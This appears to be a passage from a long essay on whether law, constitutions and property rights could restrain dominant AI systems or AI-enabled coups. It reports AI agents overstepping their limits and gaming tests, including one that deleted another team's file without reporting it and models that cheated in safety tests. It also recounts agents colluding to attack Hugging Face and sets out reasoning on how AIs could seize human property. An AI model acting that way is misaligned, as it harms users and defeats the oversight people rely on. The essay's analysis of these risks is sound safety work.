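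Salib and Goldstein also argue that law would matter even if it couldn't change what either side gained from peace or war. In a stag hunt, each side wants to cooperate if the other will, and a law that gives AIs rights can show them that humans intend to cooperate. The law would then be a focal point, much like the written limits on a ruler in Weingast's model.

They make this argument for a game in which peace is already an equilibrium. A focal point can help two sides choose between war and peace when each prefers peace as long as the other keeps it. If a dominant AI would gain more by taking everything, it doesn't have that preference, and a law can't create it. Weingast's citizens could restrain their ruler because together they were stronger. Under AI dominance, humans could agree on exactly what counted as a violation, all resist at once, and still lose. A law might still help the AIs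 coordinate with one another, if there were several and they feared each other.

If dominant AIs gave humans orders and punished disobedience, the AIs would be at the top of a hierarchy, and the humans below them would have no constitution they could enforce. If the AIs mostly ignored humans, the relationship would be more like the one between a great power and a very weak country. Denmark had allies to help it keep Greenland. Humans would need comparable protection, either goods or work that the AIs couldn't simply take, or other AIs willing to defend them.

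## Do constitutional checks survive if AI systems do the work of soldiers, officials and taxpayers?

People could become this weak without AI systems defeating anyone. Governments and companies could gradually give AI systems the jobs through which people now restrain their rulers, because the systems do the work better or more cheaply. President Yoon's attempt at martial law in South Korea failed partly because his soldiers didn't drag legislators out of the National Assembly before they could vote to end it. If he had sent machines that carried out every order, the constitution and the crowds outside would probably not have protected that vote.

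### What governments need people for

People influence a state deliberately when they vote. They also influence it because it can't function without them, and *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that this dependence may protect them more than the vote does. A state needs workers to produce what it taxes, so it has a reason to educate them. It needs soldiers and police, so it can't do too much harm to the families they come from. Officials and judges apply the law with some discretion, and any of them can refuse an order. Even a dictator needs people to staff the secret police. Kulveit and colleagues think we underrate this influence because every state so far has needed people.

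The nearest thing to an exception is a rentier state, which gets more of its income from sources such as oil than from taxes. Its government can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite without needing much from anyone else, and citizens who pay no tax tend to take less part in politics. Kulveit and colleagues expect the same in a state funded by AI profits.

A ruler's reasons for restraint can disappear without any change in the law. Suppose a ruler would gain 20 a year by cancelling elections, but people would respond with strikes that halve the state's revenue from their work.

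| Revenue from people's work | Revenue from AI | Yearly loss from strikes | Ruler's net gain from cancelling elections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 50 | −30 |
| 60 | 140 | 30 | −10 |
| 30 | 270 | 15 | +5 |

In the last row the state is three times as rich as in the first, and could pay everyone a comfortable income. But people would then depend on a state that hardly depended on them. Kulveit and colleagues warn that redistribution could in this way make the political problem worse even as it solved the economic one. Nobody could enforce the promise of an income, either, just as a crowd cannot enforce a frightened elite's promise of cheap bread.

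Norway complicates the comparison with oil, because it has earned a great deal from oil since the 1970s and is still a secure democracy. But it was a democracy before it found oil, and it still needs Norwegians as soldiers, police and officials. Retired people are perhaps a better counterexample. They do little paid work and don't serve in the army, yet many rich countries treat them generously. But they have votes and children in the civil service, and the people who keep the state running expect to retire one day. If the state needed nobody's work, no group of citizens would have the leverage to protect the others.

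Governments would still have strong reasons to replace people with AI systems. A country that insists on human soldiers may lose to one that doesn't, and a leader may like having officials who can't build a following of their own. Kulveit and colleagues stress that people as a whole could lose their influence over the state even if every AI system did what its owner asked. They add that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this.

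In the models of shifting power, a slow change was safer than a fast one because it gave the declining side less reason to fight at once. Here, a slow change also makes it harder for citizens to act together in time. When an election is cancelled, everyone learns at the same moment that it is time to object, but a state doesn't stop needing its citizens on any particular day. By the time most citizens agree that this has happened, a strike may no longer hurt the state.

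### A force that never refuses

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider a faster route in *AI-enabled coups* (2025). Seizing a country has always required help from many people, any of whom might refuse or warn others. AI systems that can plan, fight and administer could replace them. A head of state might build a force of AI systems that obey only him. Someone at an AI company might secretly build loyalty to themselves into its systems before the government buys them. Or a few people might keep the most capable systems for their own use.

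Myerson's model of the island ruler gives an idea of what replacing soldiers with machines would be worth to a ruler. With thirty captains to pay, the ruler kept 15 of the island's yearly income of 90, and his position was worth 100. If machines fought for nothing and never lost, he could keep all 90 forever, which is worth 1,800 at the same discount rate. Without captains, he would not need a court that could remove him.

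Real machines cost money, and a rival might have some too. Until AI systems could build, power and repair the machines, people would have to do it, and those engineers and factory workers would have some of the captains' leverage. To use it, they would have to find out about a plot before it succeeded and agree to stop work. Kulveit and colleagues expect that AI surveillance could let a state predict unrest and shut it down before it had any effect. Citizens would then lose the private messages that made joint resistance more common in Cason and Mui's experiment.

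### Ruling through AI and being ruled by it

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) lists a takeover by AI systems and a takeover by the humans who control them as separate dangers. After a human takeover, the systems obey a person or small group. This is a familiar kind of hierarchy, except that the rulers need hardly any other people. After an AI takeover, the systems pursue their own goals, and their former owners are as powerless as everyone else.

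Measures to stop AI systems from seizing power can make it easier for people to seize power, and vice versa. An AI system that obeys its owner perfectly will never seize power for itself, but it is what someone planning a coup would want. A system that refuses some orders is less useful to the plotter, but its owner also has less control over it if its judgment is bad.

A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that people who used AI to seize power would make it very easy for misaligned systems to take that power from them. The plotters would have to trust the systems with force, and they couldn't easily use other people to keep the systems under control. Roman emperors had a similar problem with their bodyguards, the Praetorian Guard, who murdered one emperor in AD 193 and sold the throne to the highest bidder.

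It might be hard to tell from outside which outcome had occurred. Kulveit and colleagues describe a state in which politicians still make the decisions, but ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law means. The politicians are in charge if an order from them to overrule the systems or switch them off would be carried out, but if they have never given such an order, perhaps nobody knows whether it would be.

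### Can people check what they don't understand?

Even if people can dismiss an AI official, they may not know when they should. Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that theories of government assume rulers and ruled have roughly similar minds. This similarity lets citizens follow the reasons a government gives, judge its performance and tell when it has overstepped its powers.

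Rost uses central banks to show how checks normally work. Most legislators know less about monetary policy than the bankers do, but they can read the bank's minutes, question its governor and help choose the next one. If the minutes are uninformative, the other two checks still have some effect. Rost then imagines a system far more capable than any human institution that honestly tries to do a job limited by a constitution to one field. Its overseers couldn't follow its records or its answers, so they couldn't tell whether to replace it.

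Having several checks is most valuable when they fail independently. If three independent checks each miss one abuse in ten, only one in a thousand gets past all three. But if all three depend on the same overseers, who can't recognise one abuse in ten, then one in ten gets past all three.

Some of Rost's conclusion is true by definition, because Rost calls a gap in ability "radical" once overseers can no longer judge well enough to keep the usual checks working. We still need to know how much understanding those checks require, and people already check many experts whose work they don't understand.

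In 2016 Wisconsin's supreme court let judges keep using COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, although its maker kept the workings secret. The court required only that judges receive warnings about the program and not let its score decide a sentence. Researchers later found that it predicted no better than untrained volunteers, and they didn't have to see inside it to find this out. In 2012, twelve national parliaments objected to a European Union proposal on the right to strike, and the European Commission withdrew it. They hadn't had to show that they could write a better one. (The Commission said it withdrew the proposal because it lacked support among governments, so the parliaments' objections may not have been decisive.)

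In these cases people judged experts by results or said no. They can also ask other experts, as juries do when each side in a trial calls its own. A superhuman system would weaken all these methods. Rost points out that it could influence the statistics by which people judged it. The other experts would probably have to be AI systems too, and they might share its faults. People could still say no without any special understanding, but this would be of little use if they couldn't enforce it.

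Rost's argument is most convincing where harm is hard to see, for example if an economic plan slowly moved land and energy away from human uses. It is less convincing for the abuses that constitutions usually forbid, because people can notice that an election hasn't taken place without following a system's reasoning. So precise rules like term limits should become more valuable as officials become harder to understand. But they might not stop another process Rost describes, in which a legislature repeatedly sees an AI system do well in one field and gives it another, each time by a proper vote.

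### Machines that refuse illegal orders

Human soldiers can restrain a ruler by refusing illegal orders, and perhaps AI systems could too. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents, meaning systems that can do computer work as well as human experts, should obey human laws even when their users tell them not to. The agents would have legal duties without the full rights of a person. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) applies this proposal to government, arguing that officials should verify that agents will refuse illegal instructions before trusting them with public power.

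*Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) contrasts two accounts of why people obey the law. Austin thought they obey because they fear penalties. But an AI company may not want to build in penalties that destroy its own product, a superhuman system may be impossible to switch off, and we don't know whether the threat would deter it. Hart thought people in a working legal system also use the law as a standard for judging their own conduct. An AI system that did this would obey even if nobody could punish it, so the law could still restrain dominant AI systems if developers could build in this disposition and make it last.

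AI systems would also avoid the coordination problem that human officials face in refusing orders. A soldier may be afraid to refuse alone, but copies of one system are likely to decide alike. This helps only if they decide correctly. Suppose a coup needs at least 50 of 100 officers, and each has a 40% chance of obeying. If the officers decide independently, the coup succeeds about 3% of the time. If they are copies that all make the same choice, it succeeds 40% of the time. When the chance of obeying is 60%, copies are safer, because the coup succeeds 60% of the time with them and about 98% of the time with independent officers.

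Human officers watch one another, so their choices aren't really independent either. But Kolt warns that the AI systems that write, interpret and enforce the law may all run on the same few underlying models. In that case, a fault in the systems that carry out an illegal order could also appear in the systems that are supposed to judge it.

Somebody also has to decide what is illegal. When Yoon sent troops to the National Assembly, he claimed to be using a power that the constitution gave him, and no court had ruled on it. AI systems that deferred to the president's lawyers would have obeyed him, and waiting for the Constitutional Court to rule would have taken months. If the systems had decided for themselves, they would have had both the weapons and final authority over what the law meant, like Hobbes's sovereign. A narrower rule, such as never using force against a sitting legislature,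 might avoid some of this because everyone could agree on its meaning in advance.

A ruler can also change the law first, as most presidents who tried to outstay their term limits did. Once such an attempt succeeded, law-following machines would have no reason to resist. Strict obedience to the law could also make things worse under a bad government. Human soldiers sometimes refuse lawful but monstrous orders, and officials sometimes overlook violations of unjust laws. Kolt fears that AI systems able to detect and punish every offence would end civil disobedience and perhaps some legal challenges.

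The opposite worry is that the systems would only appear to follow the law. Kolt cites the security researcher Bruce Schneier, who imagines telling an AI to make as much profit as it legally can. It might find loopholes that nobody else could understand or even notice. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, finds precedents for giving something legal duties without making it a full legal person, but doubts that developers can make an AI agent's obedience last. The agent might behave well during testing and stop once people weren't watching closely.

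AI systems may also help write the rules they are supposed to follow. Kolt's example is the document that Anthropic calls a constitution for its model Claude. Several Claude models helped write the January 2026 version, which doesn't include obeying the law among the few rules that Claude must never break. Anthropic can still rewrite the document. But if AI systems drafted a country's laws, they could gradually make those laws easier for themselves to follow, as companies have often done by lobbying.

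Even a perfectly designed AI system protects nobody if the ruler can replace it with an obedient one, just as Nixon found an official willing to dismiss Cox after two others refused. To prevent this, a legislature would have to control which systems the army buys and who may alter them. It is most likely to gain that control while it can still cut off the money, a power the English Parliament used to constrain William III.

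### AI systems that restrain one another

People could rely on many AI systems to restrain any that broke the rules, rather than trusting each system to restrain itself. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, calls such a coalition an AI Leviathan, after Hobbes, though it is closer to mutual restraint among its members than to Hobbes's sovereign. Hendrycks takes the idea from the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who argued that human groups stay more equal than those of many other social animals because weaker members band together against anyone who tries to dominate them. Weapons help them do this, since a small person with a pistol can stop a large one.

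Hendrycks adds that the coalition works only as long as no system is stronger than all the others combined. Suppose the largest of five systems has 40% of the power and the others have 15% each. The four smaller ones have 60% and can stop it. If one of them joins the largest, the remaining three have 45% against 55%. Hendrycks also notes that power is often very concentrated, and that it may be hard to find an equivalent of the pistol if AI systems have few weaknesses.

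MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest spreading data centres and the supply of advanced chips across democratic countries, and giving many parties access to the best AI. They propose this to keep people from concentrating power, but the same measures could also help keep one AI system from becoming more powerful than the rest. The measures would help less if all those parties used copies of the same system.

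A balance among AI systems doesn't by itself protect humans, just as Myerson's captains had no particular reason to protect the other islanders. Hendrycks wants humans to be part of the coalition but admits they couldn't offer advanced AI much. He compares humans and AI to corals and the algae that live inside them. The coral shelters the algae, which pass on as much as 90% of the organic material they produce. Developers might design AI systems that could function properly only if humans were doing well. But Hendrycks expects competition to work against such a design, because systems without it could do the same work more efficiently.

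He also thinks it would be catastrophic if the AI systems combined against humans. Some evidence already suggests that AI agents can combine to break rules. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 OpenAI agents that the company had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate in July 2026, and 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some agents put their own tasks at risk to gather information for the group. An AI Leviathan would need agents willing to make similar sacrifices to uphold rules.

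The other 500 or so agents didn't take part in the attack, but that doesn't mean they tried to stop it. All of them came from one company, whereas Hendrycks has in mind systems with differing goals. Such systems might find it harder to conspire, but also harder to agree on when to act against one of them, as citizens do when they disagree about what counts as an abuse.

### How well current AI agents follow rules

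Both proposals need AI systems that keep rules when they could gain by breaking them. Gray Swan, a company that tests the safety of AI models, has measured how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. In December 2026, the cheating rates in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covers 20 models and averages results over 25 scenarios, ranged from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent whose task was to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

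Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, far less often than Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Differences this large suggest that developers can do a lot to make agents follow rules. But if a government gave its agents a million tasks a day, even a 0.8% cheating rate would mean 8,000 cases a day, though most would probably be trivial.

The agents sometimes cheat even when they understand the rules. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) counted a model as cheating in its cybersecurity tests if it went outside the permitted scope or did something the rules expressly banned. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out, while Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions for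 itself. AISI treats its figures for cheating as minimums because its monitoring may have missed some cases.

Similar things happen outside such tests. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, and in 25 of them the agent both exceeded its task and deceived someone. We can't estimate from this list how common such behaviour is, because nobody knows how many incidents went unnoticed or how many tasks went well.

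It would help to know whether AI agents behave better when someone enforces the rules. In *Democracy-in-Silico*, Srinivasan and Patapati (2025) simulated a small country with 17 AI agents, including ten citizens, four legislators and a prime minister. The agents had fictional life stories, with traumas and hidden agendas, and had to deal with a budget crisis and a water shortage. Srinivasan and Patapati scored what the agents said and wrote for signs of clinging to power, such as proposals to ban the opposition from a debate.

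| Rules | Debate | Power-seeking score |
|---|---|---|
| Basic charter, weakly enforced | Free | 1.85 |
| Charter of principles in the agents' instructions | Free | 0.92 |
| Charter of principles in the agents' instructions | Led by an AI mediator | 0.45 |

The score fell by half when the agents' instructions included principles such as minority participation and public welfare, and by half again when a mediator was added. But Srinivasan and Patapati describe no penalties for breaking the charter of principles, so the study compares different instructions more than it compares stated rules with enforced ones. The score also depends on the agents' language, so agents whose instructions mention minority participation may score lower because they talk about power more politely. Each version was run only a few times. A better test would give two groups of agents the same rules and punish violations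 in only one group.

A high rate of cheating on such tasks is a bad sign for how an AI would behave if it were dominant, but a low rate is much weaker evidence that it would behave well. Cawley (2026) quotes a warning about cheating in the headline, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. The warning seems right, since an agent that breaks a plain rule to save a little effort is unlikely to keep one when it could gain a great deal. A low rate is less informative because an agent has little to gain by cheating in a routine task and its developer can retrain or withdraw it afterwards, whereas a dominant system could gain almost everything and nobody could punish it. AISI also warns that the harm from cheating could grow with a model's abilities even if the rate stayed the same.

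Researchers could test how an AI system behaves when told that nobody can stop it, but Kolt notes that AI agents often recognise tests and behave differently in them. Nor could they safely test real dominance, because the system wouldn't be dominant if they could still end the experiment.

Even among humans, good evidence on this is hard to find. In 458 BC the Romans gave Cincinnatus full authority as dictator for six months to deal with a military crisis. He resolved it and resigned within sixteen days. But Rost points out that Roman dictators had to live afterwards among people who expected them to give up power and could punish them if they didn't.

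## Would AI systems protect human property in order to protect their own?

A Roman dictator who refused to give up power had to fear other Romans. AI systems with nothing to fear from humans might still fear one another, and the economist Robin Hanson has argued since the 1990s that this could keep humans safe. If AI systems relied on property law to keep the peace among themselves, any system that robbed humans would weaken a law the others needed. The law could then protect humans even if they could no longer punish anyone or offer anything in trade.

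### Short people, tall people and retirees

Hanson first applied the argument to uploads, hypothetical copies of human minds that run on computers. Uploads could copy themselves quickly, work for low wages and soon outnumber ordinary people. Hanson's *If Uploads Come First* (1994) compares the fear that they would seize everyone else's property to a fear that short people will revolt tonight and kill all the tall people. Short people could perhaps do this, but some of their best friends are tall, and they know that blond people might be the victims next week.

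In *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers* (2009), Hanson extends this to robots. People could agree today to kill retirees or the idle rich and share out their property. Hanson thinks such an attack is too hard to organise to be worthwhile unless the victims own a great deal. Organising one attack also makes the next easier, so each attacker has more reason to fear becoming a victim. A group with friends and business partners throughout society is especially hard to attack, because its members will hear about the plan early and can suggest a different victim.

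Hanson sees no more reason for robots to exterminate humans than for people now to exterminate everyone over 100, provided that the robots become powerful gradually, mix with the rest of society and respect the same law at each step. In 1994 he warned against treating uploads as property or taxing them especially heavily. Today's AI systems are property, so the law already separates them from humans in a way he wanted to avoid.

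### Why the other states leave Alaska alone

Assadi (2026), in *The case for AI property rights*, makes a bolder claim. Salib and Goldstein expect peace partly because AIs would want to hire humans. Assadi thinks property law could protect humans even if their work was worthless and they lived entirely on rent and dividends. He proposes that AI systems with lasting goals should be free to earn wages and own things. (He is chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to the leading AI labs, so he has a professional interest in their work going ahead.)

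Assadi's main example is Alaska, where the property that the federal government doesn't own is worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a war. Assadi allows that other Americans care about Alaskans, but he thinks they hold back mainly because seizing Alaskans' property would make everyone wonder who was next. People would then stop working and investing, and even those who kept their property would find less to buy with it.

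As evidence, he cites the Bolsheviks, who took over Russian industry and requisitioned the peasants' grain between 1918 and 1921. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, he tells Daniel Filan that industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. A civil war caused part of this. The Bolsheviks also took from people who were still working, and a peasant who expects to lose his grain will plant less. Taking land and shares from humans who produced nothing would not have that effect unless the AI systems doing the work saw it as a warning.

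We can work out how frightened they would have to be. Suppose AI systems divide all human property among themselves in proportion to what each already owns. If humans own a share h of everything, each AI's wealth grows by a factor of 1/(1 − h). If it then expects to lose a fraction L of that wealth, to later robbers or to a general slump, robbing humans pays when

(1 − L)/(1 − h) > 1,

which simplifies to h > L. The AIs gain if the human share of all property is larger than the share of their own wealth that they expect to lose. If humans own 30%, only an expected loss of 30% or more will deter the AIs. If humans own 1%, an expected loss of 1% is enough.

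So human property is safest when there is little of it. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) expect full automation to leave the descendants of today's most patient AI investors in control of whole galaxies. Those fortunes would be the most tempting to take. In *Dos Capital*, a reply to their essay that also answers Assadi, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks AI systems with property rights would end up with all the capital even if they robbed nobody. If humans weren't losing their wealth fast enough, he expects the AIs would join together and take it while still respecting one another's property.

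Alaska's own history includes a seizure like this. The United States bought Alaska from Russia in 1867 without asking the Native peoples who lived there. In 1955 the Supreme Court ruled that the government owed a Tlingit group nothing for timber it had sold from land the group claimed, because Congress had never recognised the group's ownership. In 1971 Congress extinguished Native land claims across the state in return for 44 million acres, about 12% of Alaska, and nearly $1 billion. Other Alaskans had no reason to think their houses would be taken next, because the law already distinguished their titles from Native ones.

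### Three rules that AI systems might prefer

Assadi accepts that his argument fails if AI systems could settle on another rule that suited them better. He considers three such rules: property for a single AI, property for those with superhuman skill at coordinating, and property for AIs only.

A single AI that owned everything would have no other AI to alarm. This could happen if one system improved itself so quickly that no one else could keep up. In a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on r, the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort behind it doubles. If AI systems do the research, better software speeds it up, and each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. Each doubling takes about 0.7 times as long as the last at r = 2, so progress keeps accelerating, but twice as long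 at r = 0.5, so progress slows.

Assadi thinks it about as likely as not that r has exceeded 1 in recent AI research. But he puts the chance of a runaway improvement at only 5% to 10%, because a system improving that fast would have to use the chips it already had and produce its own data. He also points out that around the end of 2025, AI systems beat nearly all professional programmers in competitions but couldn't fully replace a junior developer and struggled to book a flight. From this he infers that AI will enter the economy gradually, work alongside humans for a long time and come to depend on human property law.

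Some of that evidence is already out of date. AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they write most of the code at the leading AI companies. Their abilities are still uneven, so Assadi may be right that no single system will suddenly surpass humans at everything. But AI systems could need human partners for a much shorter time than he expected, and so far they have been property themselves rather than owners of it.

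Assadi argues against the rule that only AIs may own property. He says that most natural ways of dividing the world into sides don't lead to war between AIs and humans. Alliances of humans and AIs might fight other such alliances, and later AIs might mostly fight each other. He thinks that denying AI systems rights would itself make "AIs against humans" the obvious division. In 1804, after Haiti's slaves had won their freedom and independence, the country's first ruler, Jean-Jacques Dessalines, ordered the killing of the French who remained there.

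### Is "those who produce nothing" a safe place to stop?

Filan doubts that robbing humans would frighten working AI systems. They could agree to take property only from those who produce nothing, which would leave anyone still doing useful work safe. Assadi replies that the working systems would expect to become useless too. Suppose there are three grades of AI, and the weakest can see that newer systems will one day do its work better. Once that happens, it will live on its savings, as the humans did before they were robbed, so it has reason to oppose a rule that protects only those who work.

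This reply depends on AI progress continuing long after humans have become useless, which Filan finds plausible. He is less sure that AI systems must become obsolete, because their designers could make them easy to upgrade. Assadi answers that humans might then be upgraded too, but this would protect humans only if upgrading them were practical, and human brains did not evolve to be easy to upgrade. An AI that cares only about some goal also needn't retire as a person does. It could hand its property to a newer system with the same goal instead of becoming an idle owner.

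Assadi argues that even the best AI systems would have to worry about the rest. Filan imagines that the best systems make up 60% of the workforce and weaker AIs the other 40%. If the best systems robbed humans, the weaker ones might go on strike or demand higher wages. Filan points out that the best systems could then seize the weaker ones' computers and run more copies of themselves, which no human conqueror has been able to do. Assadi replies that a computer is easier to wreck than a field, so the weaker AIs could threaten to destroy the computers. The economy might also always need small, cheap systems for simple work. They leave open whether the owners of very valuable computers would find ways to protect them.

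English history offers a rough test of Filan's line. In the 1530s the monasteries owned a large part of England's land and lived mostly on rents, and their critics called the monks idle. Between 1536 and 1540 Henry VIII closed about 800 religious houses and took their land, much of which he sold to wealthy laymen. Other owners had some reason to fear being next, because his son's government took the chantries, endowments that paid priests to pray for the dead. But lay landowners kept their estates, and those who had bought monastic land defended their titles so firmly that Mary I couldn't take the land back for the Church when she restored Catholicism. The economy didn't collapse either, and the economists Leander Heldring, James Robinson and Sebastian Vollmer have found that places where monasteries had owned land later industrialised more.

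Living under the same law as their neighbours for centuries didn't save the monks' property, though it may have helped save their lives. The king executed several abbots, but he gave pensions to most of the monks whose houses surrendered after 1538.

The economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin studied the fear of being next more formally. Their *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008) examines which groups can rule when nobody can make binding promises. A ruling group must be strong enough to defeat its rivals, and it must not contain a smaller group that could break away and rule in its place. An earlier version, *Coalition Formation in Political Games* (2006), reports that under majority rule a ruling group of three can last but a group of two almost never can, because the stronger member will get rid of the other.

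Suppose three AI systems have power of 3, 4 and 5, and humans have 0.5. The AIs rob the humans. Any two of them could now rob the third, but the stronger of those two would then rob the weaker, so the weaker refuses to take part. Robbing the humans therefore leaves the three safe from one another, and they can foresee this.

If the humans have 1.5 instead, they can join the AIs that have 3 and 4 to defeat the strongest AI. The AI with 4 can't then turn on its partners, because together they have 4.5. The humans are now useful as a counterweight, even though they have much less power than any of the AIs. If they had no power, they could never change which side wins, and no lasting ruling group in this model would include them. The model assumes that everyone's power stays the same and that no newer AI arrives, so it leaves out Assadi's main point.

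Elites have sometimes given property rights to people who had none. *Why do elites extend property rights* (2024) models this as a way to persuade those people to invest, since people have little reason to build a workshop that someone else can seize. That reason wouldn't apply to humans who had nothing to contribute.

### Could AI systems trust one another and leave humans out?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the idea that AI systems would see anyone who robs humans as a threat to themselves. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares humans to a hen. Nobody who sees a farmer take eggs from his own hen concludes that he also steals from his neighbours. Two AIs could likewise agree to respect each other's property without deciding that most of the Earth belongs to humans.

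They also think AI systems could have better ways to establish trust than watching how others behave. One AI might inspect another's mind to check that it was honest, or the two might jointly build a third AI that both trusted to look after their interests. Humans couldn't join in, because they couldn't tell a trustworthy design from one that would cheat them.

Assadi expects AIs to coordinate better than humans do, but not perfectly. Neural networks are opaque even to themselves, so sharing their internal workings may not prove much. One side could hide a back door in a jointly built enforcer, and the less capable side might fail to find it. If AIs still had to judge one another partly by past conduct, they would have some reason to avoid a reputation for theft. This is a fair reply, but the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face worked together without sharing their internal workings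 or building a joint enforcer.

Assadi also has to explain why humans respect one another's property but not that of animals. He borrows an answer from Katja Grace, who studies the risks of AI. Ants could do useful work such as cleaning the insides of pipes, but humans can't explain the job to them or offer to pay. AIs could talk to humans, so Assadi thinks they would include humans in any arrangements humans could understand. Amazon doesn't take the cart of a man who sells ice cream on a beach, even though he may not understand Amazon's legal structure.

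But police and courts have power over both Amazon and the ice cream seller, so Amazon isn't the strongest member of their shared order. If Amazon tried to take the seller's cart, the police and courts would protect it. The example therefore relies on third-party enforcement, which humans would lack if AI systems ran the police and courts.

Filan adds that animals clearly don't want to die, yet people kill them without worrying that AI systems may follow their example. Assadi answers that animals don't respect a rule against killing either, and that until recently hardly anyone had thought about future AIs. Filan's impression, however, is that most people who work on the risks of AI still eat meat. They have thought more than almost anyone about being at the mercy of a more capable mind, but most of them seem not to have changed their diet in order to influence how AI systems will treat humans.

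### Reasons that hold for any agents, and reasons that hold only for humans

Grace has asked why human majorities usually leave small minorities alone. If the reasons apply to any agents that live under law, they should apply to AI systems too. One reason is that anyone who tries to organise a robbery may approach the wrong person and suffer for it, and another is the fear of setting a precedent. Neither seems to depend on human psychology. But people also hold back out of compassion, and many go along with whatever their society already does. Retirees are poor evidence for Hanson because people may spare them out of affection.

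She suggests looking instead at people whom the majority wouldn't mind robbing, such as criminals or a hated minority. Her impression was that they usually fare badly but still better than they would without law, though she hadn't studied the matter closely. American slavery is hard for the optimists to explain. For about two centuries, courts protected the property of white Americans while treating enslaved people as part of it. Slaveholders could see whom the law protected and had little reason to fear that they would be enslaved next. Slavery ended after a civil war in which the slaveholders fought to keep it.

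Grace concludes that a clear dividing line between groups is dangerous because it weakens both general reasons not to rob the weaker one. Everyone on the stronger side expects the rest to join in, so the organisers have less to fear. Afterwards the robbery looks like a special case, with no obvious next victim. She thinks humans would be safer among many different kinds of AI and mixtures of human and machine, and less safe if humans and AIs lived under separate laws.

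This is a problem for anyone who wants to give AI systems property but keep them under control. Salib and Goldstein would deny them privacy and the right to copy themselves freely, and there are good reasons for both limits. But each limit that applies only to AIs also reminds them that they are being treated as a separate group from humans.

### The Cherokee and the Tasmanians

Assadi believes that conquerors take everything less often than people say, and that they seldom gain by it. He says the Mongols, the Spanish in Mexico and the British in India left many people with their property. In his account, the Mongols planned to kill the population of northern China and turn the land into pasture, until an adviser named Yelü Chucai persuaded them to tax the Chinese instead. They spared the peasants because the peasants could pay. The Spanish and the British kept local nobles partly because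 the nobles helped them govern. Humans who produced nothing and had no followers could neither pay taxes nor help AIs govern.

Assadi contrasts two American policies towards the Cherokee. President Jefferson wanted them to take up modern farming, which would need less land, and give up the rest of their land. President Jackson broke the treaties and drove them out. Assadi considers Jackson's policy unjust and also irrational, because other tribes learned not to trust the United States and its wars against them became more expensive.

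The two policies were closer than this suggests. George Washington's government had begun the farming programme in the 1790s. In 1802 Jefferson's administration promised Georgia that it would end Indian land ownership there as soon as it could do so peacefully and on reasonable terms. The next year Jefferson wrote privately that he would be glad to see influential Indians run into debt, because they would then sell land to pay it. He expected the tribes either to become American citizens or to move beyond the Mississippi. The historian Anthony Wallace traces the removal policy to him in *Jefferson and the Indians* (1999).

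The Cherokee had also done much of what Assadi recommends. By 1828 they had farms, a written constitution and a newspaper, and the richest owned plantations worked by slaves. They took their case to American courts, and in 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on their land. Georgia ignored the ruling and gave the land to its white citizens by lottery. In 1835 a small group of Cherokee signed a treaty of removal that their government rejected, and the Senate ratified it by a single vote. In 1838 the army forced out most of those who remained, and by a common estimate about 4,000 people died.

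Assadi is right that removal did the United States some harm. The war to drive the Seminoles from Florida lasted seven years and killed about 1,500 American soldiers. But Claudio Saunt's *Unworthy Republic* (2020) describes planters, speculators and northern bankers who expected to profit from the land the southern tribes lost, much of which became cotton plantations. Many of the people who pushed for removal gained from it, whether or not the country as a whole did. Georgia's lottery winners could buy and sell their new land without much fear that the state would take it from them next.

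Filan concludes instead from the case that property rights are hard to restore once someone has broken them. He imagines that each AI has a 0.5% chance of starting to rob humans, and that once one starts, the others have less reason to hold back. With 100 independent AIs, the chance that at least one starts is about 39%. Assadi replies that the others might stop the first robber to protect the system, as he thinks the United States should have stopped settlers from invading Cherokee land. But the settlers, unlike the Cherokee, could vote in Georgia.

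Assadi thinks Tasmania is the case where the conquerors most plausibly gained by taking everything. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia about 12,000 years ago, and he says its people then lost most of their technology. He adds that they had no authorities with whom the British could negotiate. George Arthur, who governed the colony during the war with the Tasmanians, later regretted that the British had not made a treaty at the start. In *Fate of a Free People* (1995), the historian Henry Reynolds argues that the survivors did reach an agreement with Arthur's agent, George Augustus Robinson, before they left for an island in Bass Strait. In 1846 some of them petitioned Queen Victoria, insisting that they were not prisoners and had given up their country freely after defending it.

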